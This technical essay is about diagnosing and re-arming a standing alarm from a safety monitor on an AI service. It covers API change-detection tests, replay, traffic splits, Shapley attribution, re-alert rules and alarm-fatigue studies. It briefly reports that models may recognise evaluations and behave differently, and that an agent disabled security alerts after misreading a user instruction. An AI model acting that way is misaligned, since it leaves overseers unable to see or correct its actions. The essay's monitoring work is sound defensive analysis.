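A fixed set of prompts can show that the system has changed more easily than it can show how many of the 500 extra flags the change explains. Suppose the update alone raises the flag rate on the old mix of requests from 0.4% to 0.6%. In a set of 1,000 ordinary requests, that is a rise from four flags to six, which is too small to notice. In a set of requests close to the classifier's boundary, the flag rate would change much more, but it would no longer resemble the rate in production.

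OpenAI reports that it measures alignment, meaning how far its models behave as intended, through both fixed evaluations and monitoring of real use. Models are hard to compare on production data because users and tasks change, whereas a fixed evaluation gives every model the same tasks. But a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, contrary to what one might expect. Models that did better on the evaluation still tended to do better in production. A fixed evaluation is therefore reasonable evidence of which of two versions behaves better, but weaker evidence of how often either will misbehave with real users.

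### Changes in another company's model

A team that uses another company's model through an API sends prompts and receives text, so it has to infer from the text whether the provider has changed the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of completions, one from the API and one from either a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the model is the same, completions from different samples should match as often as completions from the same sample.

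With 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model, such as one compressed to save money, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each running one provider's version of one of four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for the same method when a provider substitutes a compressed model at random. For smaller models, the chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. The same model could also look different when it ran on different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that checks how highly a trusted local copy of the model ranks the tokens from the API. A team can't use this if its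 provider keeps the weights private.

Running such tests often enough to date a change is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output, with the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over repeated requests.

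The researchers tested three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Their own method had a 0.915 probability of scoring a comparison between the original and an altered model higher than a comparison of the original with itself. For Gao and colleagues' test, the probability was 0.670. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with the researchers' method, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

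They then queried 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. The true number of changes is therefore unknown, but a team that assumes its provider's model is constant is taking a considerable risk.

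Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large gateway returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A model then nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt, but its answer to a tied prompt still varies. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. To find tied prompts, they sent many short prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer.

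The daily check uses three answers to each of five tied prompts. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a single prompt would give too many false alarms. The researchers averaged over the five prompts and counted a change only if the result stayed different for at least four days. They found eight such changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

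These tests are almost too sensitive for a team with a standing alarm. Both newer methods can often detect one extra training step on a single example, which would rarely affect the flag rate. They also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. A positive result shows that the provider changed something and gives a date for the change log. To find out whether the change explains the alarm, the team has to measure its effect on real requests.

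### Replaying saved traffic

In a replay, the team runs requests saved before the alarm through the old and new models and scores both sets of answers with the current monitor. Because the requests and the monitor are the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the model. This is the most direct test of the team's explanation, but it requires the old model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's version. Before a release, OpenAI takes recent conversations up to a given point, has the new model write the next reply, and estimates how often each kind of misbehavior will occur. After the release, the researchers check the estimates by taking the same measurement on real traffic. They used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. According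 to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its real use. A team with a standing alarm should also fix its predictions first if it can, because a prediction made afterwards is easy to adjust to match the 900 flags already on the dashboard.

Replay does not capture how users adapt to a new model. If the new model is better at finding software flaws, people will ask it for things they never asked the old one, and saved requests contain none of these. Users also respond to what the model has just written. Regenerating one reply does not show how the person would have continued, so replay can miss misuse that develops over several turns.

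Agents are harder to replay because they act on an environment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a mock replay, which gives the new model the recorded outputs of its tools, from a live replay, which runs the original plan again on real systems. A live replay can give different results because the world has changed since the original run. A mock replay avoids this problem, but it has no recorded output to return if the new model makes a tool call that the old one didn't. For such cases, OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tool's response from the recorded calls and a snapshot of the code. Inconsistencies in these responses can reveal to the agent that the environment is artificial.

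*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar compromise for customer-service agents. The developers could simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes, but they used mocks in place of every tool that changes something, so the simulation did not test persistent state or side effects. A monitor that scores what an agent does to a database or a customer's account would have no real changes to score in such a replay.

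Privacy rules limit which conversations a team may use. OpenAI analyzed only those from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. People planning misuse may be more likely to refuse, and the replay would then underestimate how often harmful requests occur. OpenAI also points out that developers usually cannot share private conversations with outside investigators.

### Splitting live traffic

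To include users' reactions to each model, the team can randomly assign current users to the old or the new model and compare flag rates on the same day. Both groups start with the same mix of requests, and any outside event affects both. Suppose the team returns 10% of users to the old model, and they produce about 60 flags a day while the other 90% produce 810. The flag rate is then 0.6% for the old model and 0.9% for the new one, so the update raises the rate by 0.3 percentage points on current traffic. The old model's rate has also risen, from 0.4% to 0.6%, which the update can't have caused unless it changed what people ask for.

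The team should assign each account to only one model, because a person who uses both in one conversation could carry habits from one to the other. Determined misusers can still distort the comparison. If the new model is easier to exploit, someone with many accounts will soon work out which ones reach it and use only those. Their flags will then appear only in the new group and look like an effect of the update. In a sense they are, because the update made the misuse possible, but a team looking for a harmless explanation could easily read them as a higher rate of false positives.

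A split also keeps the old model in service. That is hard to justify if the update fixed a safety problem.

### Rescoring old transcripts

The monitor may have changed along with the model. To check, the team runs the current monitor on transcripts from before the alarm and compares the new scores with the ones recorded at the time. The transcripts are the same, so if the monitor flagged 0.4% of them then and flags 0.6% now, it has become stricter. This check is quick and doesn't involve users, so it makes sense to do it before the replay.

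If the monitor gives old transcripts the same scores as before, it probably hasn't changed on the kind of text the old model wrote. It could still score the new model's answers wrongly. For example, a classifier trained on short answers may flag long ones more often, and rescoring old transcripts would not reveal this. To check, the team needs people to judge a sample of flagged answers from both models. The team can compare scores only if the company kept both the transcripts and their original scores.

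An AI system can also interfere with its monitor. OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. If the transcripts survive, rescoring them would show conversations that score above the limit but have no alert on record.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

All of these tests can miss a fault in the equipment that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. None was an intended model update or a change in users. Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints rather than a safety monitor, but it had much the same difficulty diagnosing the cause.

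On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On August 25, engineers misconfigured another group of servers, which caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in some answers to English questions. At about the same time, they deployed a change that exposed a hidden compiler bug, which could make the model drop its most likely next word. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

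Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, which seemed ordinary. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports appeared to have no common cause. Benchmarks and trial releases to small groups of users did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed.

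A daily set of 100 fixed prompts would probably not have helped much at first. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, fewer than one prompt a day would have reached a wrong server, though at the peak about 16 would have. Replaying the prompts on correctly configured test servers would have found nothing, because the model itself was fine. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic has since decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A team with a standing alarm should likewise send its fixed prompts through the same route as its users' requests, and break down the flag rate by server type and platform as well as by model version.

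### Dividing the rise between model and traffic

Often both the model and the traffic have changed, and the team wants to know how much each contributed. Suppose that in the worked example, requests about cybersecurity grew from 10% to 20% of traffic. The update raised the flag rate from 0.2% to 0.3% on general requests and from 2.2% to 3.3% on cyber requests. The total flag rate is the sum over the kinds of request,

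$$F(m, r) = \sum_c m_c\, r_c,$$

where $m_c$ is the share of traffic of kind $c$ and $r_c$ its flag rate. There are four combinations:

| | Old traffic mix | New traffic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old flag rates | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| New flag rates | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If the team changes the traffic mix first, the total flag rate goes from 0.4% to 0.6% and then to 0.9%, so traffic accounts for 0.2 points and the model for 0.3. If it changes the model first, the model accounts for 0.2 points and traffic for 0.3. Neither order is more correct, and the results differ by 0.1 points because the update raised the flag rate most on the requests that became more common.

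The Shapley value, from game theory, resolves this by averaging each change's effect over all possible orders. Here it attributes 0.25 points to each change, or 250 of the 500 extra flags. If the monitor changed too, there would be six orders to average and eight combinations to measure. Replay can provide measurements for combinations that never occurred in production, by running old requests through the new model and new requests through the old one.

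Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use this method to explain why a prediction model gets worse in a new setting. They removed some older patients from US Midwestern hospital data to create a shift with a known source. They then trained a model on this data to predict deaths in intensive care and tested it on hospitals in the South. The Brier score, a measure of error, rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they trained a new model with more data on older Midwestern patients, the gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. This supports the finding that age mattered, but it doesn't test the 29.5% figure, and nobody knows what truly caused the rest of the increase.

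The method assumes that the shifts are independent and that the researcher knows which variables affect which and has observed all of them. Independence is doubtful after a model release. If more people sent cyber requests because the new model is better at them, the update also caused the change in traffic, and arguably all 0.5 points should be attributed to the update. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example that the right attribution for the same change in error can depend on which variable causes the other, and that the data alone generally can't determine this.

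Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take more care over requests that were rare or absent before the change. There is little old data on how the model handled these, so a comparison of old and new rates means little. Their method compares the rates only on a shared mix, which gives each kind of input a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p\,q}{p + q},$$

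where $p$ and $q$ are its shares before and after. The weight is small if either share is small. In the example, the shared mix has 13.6% cyber requests. The change in flag rates then accounts for 0.24 points and the change in traffic for 0.26, close to the Shapley result. For a kind of request that nobody sent before, the weight is zero, and the method counts all of its flags as a change in traffic.

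Missing information can lead a team to misidentify the cause of a shift. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The researchers' method for explaining the drop attributed much of it to a change in how the other characteristics relate to employment, but that apparent change came from the omitted difference in education. When they added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Similarly, an AI team that records the topic of each request but not, for example, the age of the account could mistake an influx of new misusers for an effect of a model update.

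### The part that remains unexplained

This kind of decomposition always accounts for the whole rise, so it leaves no unexplained remainder for a team to investigate. Suppose that, as in the earlier variant of the worked example, 100 of the 900 flags come from a misuse campaign, and that all 100 are on cyber requests. The update alone would have raised the flag rate on cyber requests to only 2.8%, and the campaign accounts for the rest of the rise to 3.3%. The table above would be the same. The Shapley calculation would attribute about 75 of the campaign's flags to the model and 25 to traffic, so the team would have a harmless explanation for all the flags, including those caused by the attack.

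Replaying requests from before the campaign through the new model can expose the difference. The replay would give flag rates of 0.3% on general requests and 2.8% on cyber requests. With the new traffic mix, those rates predict 800 flags a day, which explains 400 of the 500 extra flags and leaves 100 to investigate. It is easy to treat a rise as solved once 80% of it is explained. Staff in a pipeline control room have dismissed alarms from a real rupture because they had a familiar explanation for them. At Anthropic, an engineer who found the routing error could have explained many of the complaints while two other bugs continued.

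This works only if the prediction is precise. If the team replays 2,000 cyber requests, the standard error in its prediction is about 74 flags a day, and a gap of 100 could easily be chance. With 27,000 requests, the error falls to about 20. Even combined with ordinary daily variation of 28, that would make the gap nearly three standard errors on a single day, and clearer after a week.

A gap can come from misuse or from legitimate users starting to ask for new things. Either way, it helps the team choose which conversations to read. All of the unexplained flags are on cyber requests, so a random sample of 22 flagged cyber conversations has a 97% chance of including at least one from the campaign, the same chance as the earlier sample of 30 from the whole service.

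## Alerting again when an acknowledged alarm gets worse

Replaying saved requests or splitting live traffic can take days, and an acknowledged alarm stays silent in the meantime. In the worked example, the alarm would re-arm only if flags fell below 480 a day, but the new model produces about 900. A re-alert rule notifies people again if the problem grows, changes or goes unresolved for too long.

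### Six triggers

The table applies six possible triggers to the campaign that adds 60 flags a day from day 6. As before, it assumes that the number of flags from ordinary traffic varies only as much as it would if the flags were independent.

| Trigger | Setting in the example | Chance of firing on the campaign's first day | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, higher limit | 1,020 flags | 2.6% | Less than one in 50 years | Any rise that stays below the limit |
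| Rise above the level at acknowledgment | 10% above 900, or 990 | 16% | One in two years | Small rises, and misuse already under way at acknowledgment |
| Rate of increase | 127 flags more than the day before | 6% | One in two years | Slow growth |
| New kind of event, account or target | More than 40 flags of one kind, where 20 is normal | Over 99% if all 60 flags are of one kind | One in about two and a half years | Misuse that looks like the existing flags |
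| Second independent monitor | Depends on the monitor | Depends on the monitor | Depends on the monitor | Whatever both monitors miss |
| Timed repeat | Every seven days | None until day 8 | One a week | Everything between repeats |

Hospitals often use a second, higher limit. As *Predictive Monitoring of Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms in Neonates Under Intensive Care* explains, a baby's monitor gives a yellow alarm when a vital sign crosses one limit and a red alarm when it crosses a second that indicates possible danger. The higher limit is useful only if it is above the new normal level. If the AI team had set its second limit at 600 before the update, both alarms would have fired on day 1 and both would still be active. A second alarm can also fail, as one did before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in 2005.

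A limit set relative to the level at acknowledgment works whatever the count is after the update, but it needs a good estimate of that level. If the engineer stores a single day's count and it happens to be 930, the limit becomes 1,023, and the average wait to detect the campaign grows from six days to about seven weeks. If it happens to be 870, the limit becomes 957, and ordinary traffic crosses it about once every five weeks.

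The rate-of-increase trigger compares each day with the day before, so it has only one good chance to catch a campaign that starts suddenly and then stays level. If it misses the jump on day 6, the daily difference averages zero again from day 7. A campaign that grows by five flags a day will probably never set it off. The trigger suits incidents that become serious within hours, where a team would compare hours or minutes instead of days.

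Counting flags by kind of request works far better in this example than counting the total. Suppose the 900 flags fall into 45 kinds of request, with 20 flags in each. The random variation in one kind is about 4.5 flags a day, compared with 30 for the total, so an extra 60 flags of one kind are easy to see. The trigger fails if the campaign spreads evenly over all 45 kinds, because each would then gain only one or two flags.

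New accounts need a different rule because some appear every day. For example, the team could alert again when an account that was absent at acknowledgment reaches five flags. For an agent, the equivalent of a new account is a computer system or organization that the agent had not tried to reach before. A single attempt may justify a page if the possible harm is severe. Similarly, under the NRC's rule for shared alarms, a second fault makes an acknowledged light flash again.

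A second monitor helps to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. If two monitors each miss 20% of campaigns independently, only 4% of campaigns get past both. If both depend on the same classifier, they will miss mostly the same campaigns, and a single model update may put both in permanent alarm. Staff who read a random sample of conversations depend less on the classifier than a second dashboard built on its scores.

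A timed repeat is the only one of the six that catches an alarm everyone has forgotten. It doesn't indicate whether the problem has grown, so the message should show the current level next to the level at acknowledgment. Repeats can also become a nuisance. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that at Mott Children's Hospital, the sepsis alert kept returning unless the nurse filled in a screening form exactly as its designers intended. Some of the excess follow-up alerts were therefore caused by the form rather than by the patient's condition.

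### The procedure

The triggers need a record of what the person knew when acknowledging the alarm. In the example, the whole procedure could look like this:

```
when the alarm first fires:
    ceiling = 3 * original_baseline       # 1,200 flags a day

when someone acknowledges it:
    level  = average daily count since the shift began
    mix    = average count for each kind, account and target
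    cause  = the engineer's explanation and the evidence for it
    expiry = today + 7 days

every day while the alarm is open:
    if count > ceiling:                               re-alert
    if count > 1.10 * level:                          re-alert
    if count - yesterday's count > 127:               re-alert
    if a kind, account or target is far above mix:    re-alert
    if an independent monitor fires:                  re-alert
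    if today >= expiry:                               re-alert
    if count < 480 on 7 days in a row:                close
```

A re-alert makes the alarm unacknowledged again, and whoever acknowledges it next must make a new record. On day 1 the team has only one count to average, so the first acknowledgment should expire after a day or two.

The stated cause is more useful if it leads to a prediction that the next engineer can check. If the cause is "The update raised flags on cyber requests", the extra flags should be on cyber requests. If a replay has predicted 800 flags a day, the team should store 800 as the level, even though the dashboard shows 900. The limit is then 880, and the count will probably cross it within a day or two, which is the right result because nobody has explained the other 100 flags.

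The alarm should close only after a sustained return to normal. If the team goes back to the old model while the campaign continues, and the count averages 460, it will be under 480 on about 83% of days. A rule that closes the alarm on the first normal day would then probably close it immediately. A rule that requires seven normal days in a row would have about a 27% chance of closing it in the first week.

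### Repeated acknowledgment

If every acknowledgment stores a new level, the limit moves up each time. With an allowed rise of $r$, the level the team has accepted after $n$ further acknowledgments can reach

$$L_n = L_0\,(1+r)^n.$$

With $r = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, this is 2.6 times the first level. In the example, the accepted level could rise from 900 to about 2,330 flags a day, almost six times the original baseline of 400. Each rise is at most 10%, and a different engineer may approve each one. As with repeated resets, a misuse campaign that grows slowly enough could stay under the limit throughout.

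The limit can rise even if the average count doesn't. Re-alerts happen on days when the count is unusually high, so an engineer who stores that day's count sets the next limit too high. During the campaign, the count averages 960 but might reach 995 by chance one day. If the engineer attributes this to the update and stores 995, that one mistake raises the next limit to 1,094, which a campaign of the same size will almost never cross. Storing an average over several days mostly prevents this.

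Averaging doesn't stop real growth from moving the limit, so the team also needs a ceiling that no acknowledgment can change. The pseudocode sets it at three times the original baseline, or 1,200 flags. Starting from 900, three rises of 10% bring the accepted level to 1,198, and a fourth would cross the ceiling. The team can't calculate the ceiling from the latest accepted level, because it would then rise with each acknowledged increase. Resetting the baseline to 900 and recalculating the ceiling would also raise it, to 2,700.

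The ceiling limits how much the team can overlook, but it detects very little. A campaign of 300 flags a day on top of the 900 would cross it on about half of all days, while the campaign of 60 would never reach it. The developer therefore has to choose the multiple by judging how much unexplained misuse it will tolerate. If legitimate growth eventually makes the ceiling too low, someone other than the engineer on call should raise it, based on new evidence such as a replay. The team also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to the number of flags or to their share of traffic. If traffic doubles, a ceiling on the share allows twice as much misuse.

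Some hospital software combines adjustable limits with fixed ones. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes Alarm Advisor, a program for bedside monitors in a medical intensive care unit. When staff silence the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or a vital sign spends more than 20% of that time beyond its limit, the program suggests that the nurse adjust the limit. It does this only for yellow alarms, not for red ones such as those for an extremely fast heart rate, so repeated silencing never leads it to suggest loosening the most important limits.

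### What existing software provides

OPC UA supports several of these triggers. The OPC Foundation gives the example of a temperature alarm with high and critically high levels inside the same active state. Its *5.8 Alarm model* lets engineers assign each level its own severity and also defines rate-of-change alarms. The software records when the alarm became active separately from when it last changed level, so a display could show that an alarm has been active for nine days and critically high for 20 minutes. Engineers should test whether a change of level makes a sound after the alarm has been acknowledged, since GE Vernova's iFIX raises no new alarm by default.

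If an algorithm adjusts an alarm's limits, OPC UA can also store the original limits so that operators can undo the changes. A team could use these stored values to calculate a ceiling.

For timed repeats, the standard has an optional re-alarm time, which the IEC added to match IEC 62682, the international counterpart of ISA-18.2. If the alarm has not returned to normal by the end of this time, the software raises it again as if it had just begun, and an acknowledged alarm becomes unacknowledged. The software also changes the alarm's recorded start to the time of the repeat. An alarm that has been on for three weeks can therefore look an hour old, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find standing alarms. An optional counter counts the repeats until the alarm returns to normal, and the OPC Foundation notes that some systems use this count to raise the alarm's priority.

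By default, Alertmanager repeats a notification every four hours while an alert is still firing, according to Robust Perception's *Configuring Throttling and Repetition*. The timing is approximate because, as Red Hat's *Clarify meaning of repeat_interval setting in Alertmanager config* explains, the program sends repeats during its regular cycle for checking a group of alerts. Alertmanager has no acknowledged state, so an engineer who wants to stop the repeats has to silence the alert, which also stops any message about a worse reading.

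Another Alertmanager setting comes closer to triggering on new kinds of event. When a new alert joins a group that people have already been notified about, Alertmanager waits five minutes by default, then sends another notification. This helps only if the team's monitor produces a separate alert for each kind of request. If it produces a single alert for the overall flag rate, a new kind of misuse adds no new alert to the group.

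Paging tools such as PagerDuty have an acknowledged state and can return an incident to its original state if nobody resolves it within a set time. Like OPC UA's re-alarm time and Alertmanager's repeat interval, this timeout depends only on elapsed time. A team that wants another alert when flags rise from 900 to 1,500 has to write that rule itself.

### Lockout periods in hospitals

Hospitals have studied a closely related problem. A program that recalculates a patient's risk every few minutes would keep sending alerts while the risk stayed high, so many systems impose a lockout, a fixed period after an alert during which the same patient can't set off another. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* used a 15-minute lockout for a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, while other studies have used lockouts of up to 24 hours.

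In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that a lockout, which mutes alerts for a set time after each one, could leave a model little better than chance. They examined 31,951 hospitalizations in which a commercial sepsis model calculated a score every 15 minutes without showing it to staff. For every hour of each stay, they compared the highest recent score with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The model's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.62. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With an eight-hour lockout, the AUC fell to 0.53.

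Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, which then mute the alerts closer to onset. A standing alarm on an AI system creates the same risk if a harmless update triggers it and a misuse campaign follows. The lockout was also long compared with the model's median warning, which was two hours among the patients it flagged before sepsis began.

The fall to 0.53 may overstate the harm. If an alert correctly goes off six hours before sepsis, the lockout mutes later alerts for the same event, and an hour-by-hour analysis may count the muted alerts as failures even though the clinician was already warned. The study also simulated the lockout on past data, so it doesn't show what clinicians would have done.

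A program for children's intensive care performed better with a longer lockout. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, simulated lockouts of 0, 12 and 24 hours on two years of past admissions. With hourly predictions and a 12-hour lockout, the program alerted before 80% of emergencies such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations. It would have produced about ten alerts per 12-hour shift in a unit of 100 beds. However, any alert in the 24 hours before an emergency counted as a success, even if the program was silent for the last 12.

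The same program then ran on live data for 90 days in early 2026, again without showing its alerts to staff. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected 73% of 99 emergencies between one and 24 hours ahead, with a 12-hour lockout and 0.21 alerts per patient per day. The paper's counts also show the value of alerting again. The program alerted at least an hour before the first emergency in 41 admissions, and in 24 of these the first alert came more than a day ahead. If the first alert had muted all later ones, those 24 patients would have had no alert in the last day before the emergency. With the 12-hour lockout, 19 of them did.

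Repeated alerts can themselves be evidence of a serious problem. In the live run, patients who had an emergency averaged 1.00 alerts a day, compared with 0.15 for the others. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* also found more alerts, including more critical ones, among patients who later moved to intensive care than among those who went home normally. An AI team could therefore count re-alerts since the first acknowledgment and, for example, pass the alarm to a more senior person after the third.

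*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes the closest match to the procedure above, a cardiac intensive care system that groups high scores into episodes. The system alerts again if the patient's risk climbs well above its level at the start of the episode, and it closes the episode after a sustained fall. In a replay on data from past patients, grouping cut alerts from 21.2 to 2.11 per patient per day at a threshold that caught 90% of the five-minute periods preceding a deterioration. The replay shows that a system can re-alert on rising risk and still produce few alerts. But it stopped at each patient's first deterioration, so it can't show whether the policy would catch a second problem that began during an existing episode.

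None of these studies looks at a monitor of AI behavior, and none compares a re-alert rule with a plain lockout while staff respond to the alerts. A second problem is also easier to miss in a flag rate, which combines thousands of users, than in a single patient's score. The hospital results still support basing the lockout length on how fast harm develops, which may be within minutes for an AI agent.

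### Missed worsening and extra alerts

Repeating an alert every four hours produces 42 messages a week for one standing alarm, all identical if nothing has changed. In the example, triggering on a rise above the stored level, a fast increase or a new kind of request would produce about one false alarm every nine months. With a weekly repeat added, these triggers would send roughly one message a week and protect much better against a second incident.

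These numbers depend on the count varying as little as the example assumes. If the standard deviation is 60 flags instead of 30, the limit of 990 and the rate-of-increase limit each produce a false alarm about every 15 days. The team could widen the limits, or wait for more than one breach before alerting. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* reports that requiring several warnings within a time window before an alert reduced the false-alarm ratio from 21.39% to 3.18%, but also reduced the share of sepsis patients detected from 93.05% to 88.19%.

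Accepting a day's delay to avoid false alarms makes sense for a flag rate made up mostly of minor violations, where the delay does little harm. For the most serious kinds of request, a team should probably re-alert on the first breach and accept the extra false alarms.

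## How people respond to alarms that are often false or always on

The re-alert rules in the worked example help only if somebody acts on the page. Psychologists, hospital researchers and aviation researchers have studied how people respond when many alarms mean nothing. In laboratory experiments, people respond to such alarms less often or more slowly. The evidence from real workplaces is mixed, and nearly all of it concerns alarms that fire repeatedly, so it applies only indirectly to one alarm that stays on for days.

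### Laboratory experiments

Psychologists call the tendency to discount warnings after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the 1970s by warning volunteers of an unpleasant event, cancelling the event, and measuring how much fear a second, similar warning produced. The second warning tended to frighten them less. But people can act on a warning without feeling afraid, so later researchers measured whether and how fast people responded.

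Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings if the danger is rare. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) starts from this problem. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 daily conversations in the worked example are real misuse, and the classifier catches 18 of them. It flags 400 conversations in all, so 4.5% of its flags are correct.

When alarms are often false, people usually respond to only some of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

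Matching works badly if the alarms all look alike. With $N$ alarms of which $k$ are real, a person who matches responds to $k$ of them and catches on average

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

real ones. A reviewer of the 400 flags would read 18 a day and find 0.8 of the 18 real cases. After the model update raises the total to 900, the same reviewer would still read 18 but find only 0.36.

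If a check costs $c$ and a missed incident costs $C$, checking an alarm that is real with probability $p$ is worthwhile whenever $pC > c$. When $p$ is the same for every alarm, the reviewer should check all of them or none. If 18 of 900 flags are real, checking them all is worthwhile when a missed incident costs more than 50 times as much as a check. The 10% who responded to all alarms or none therefore had the right kind of strategy, although they may have chosen the wrong one of the two. Responding to only some alarms makes sense when people can tell which ones are more likely to be real.

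*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in 40 of them. One group had no alert, and the other three had voice alerts of differing quality.

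| Group | Alerts in 80 trials | Failures without an alert | Mean response time to a failure | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | None | 40 | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect alerts | 40, all true | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| False alarms | 72, of which 32 false | 0 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Misses | 8, all true | 32 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The students who got false alarms took about a second longer than those whose alerts missed failures. The difference is large, about 1.4 standard deviations, but it comes from only 15 people after the researchers dropped one. The false alarms also made students slower and less accurate than those who had no alerts. Because the alert sounded in 90% of trials, the false-alarm group comes closest to having an alarm that is always on, and the result suggests that such an alarm can be worse than none.

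Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, trusting that all is well when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. But the students with false alarms also did worse at the joystick task in trials where the alert stayed silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole system, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. The frequent interruptions may also have been enough to disrupt the joystick task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that when pilots used an imperfect traffic alert, more false alerts reduced compliance but improved performance on the other task, so the effect on reliance isn't settled.

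Misses did not reduce compliance. When the alert that missed most failures sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as with perfect alerts. They also caught about 95% of the failures this alert missed, because the gauge was on the screen in front of them. An AI team that raises its alarm limit and accepts more misses has no such gauge, and would have to read conversations to find what the monitor missed.

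The screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had answered correctly. An AI team that ignores a flag rarely finds out whether it was real, so its members may come to respond at a rate that depends little on how reliable the monitor is.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospital researchers use the term alarm fatigue for desensitization caused by too many alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for it in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. They judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable, avoiding the words "true" and "false". A valid alarm correctly reports the patient's condition, and an actionable alarm is a valid one that led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation.

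In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. Many alarms that follow a model update are probably also valid but not actionable, and a more accurate count would not get rid of them.

The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

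| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
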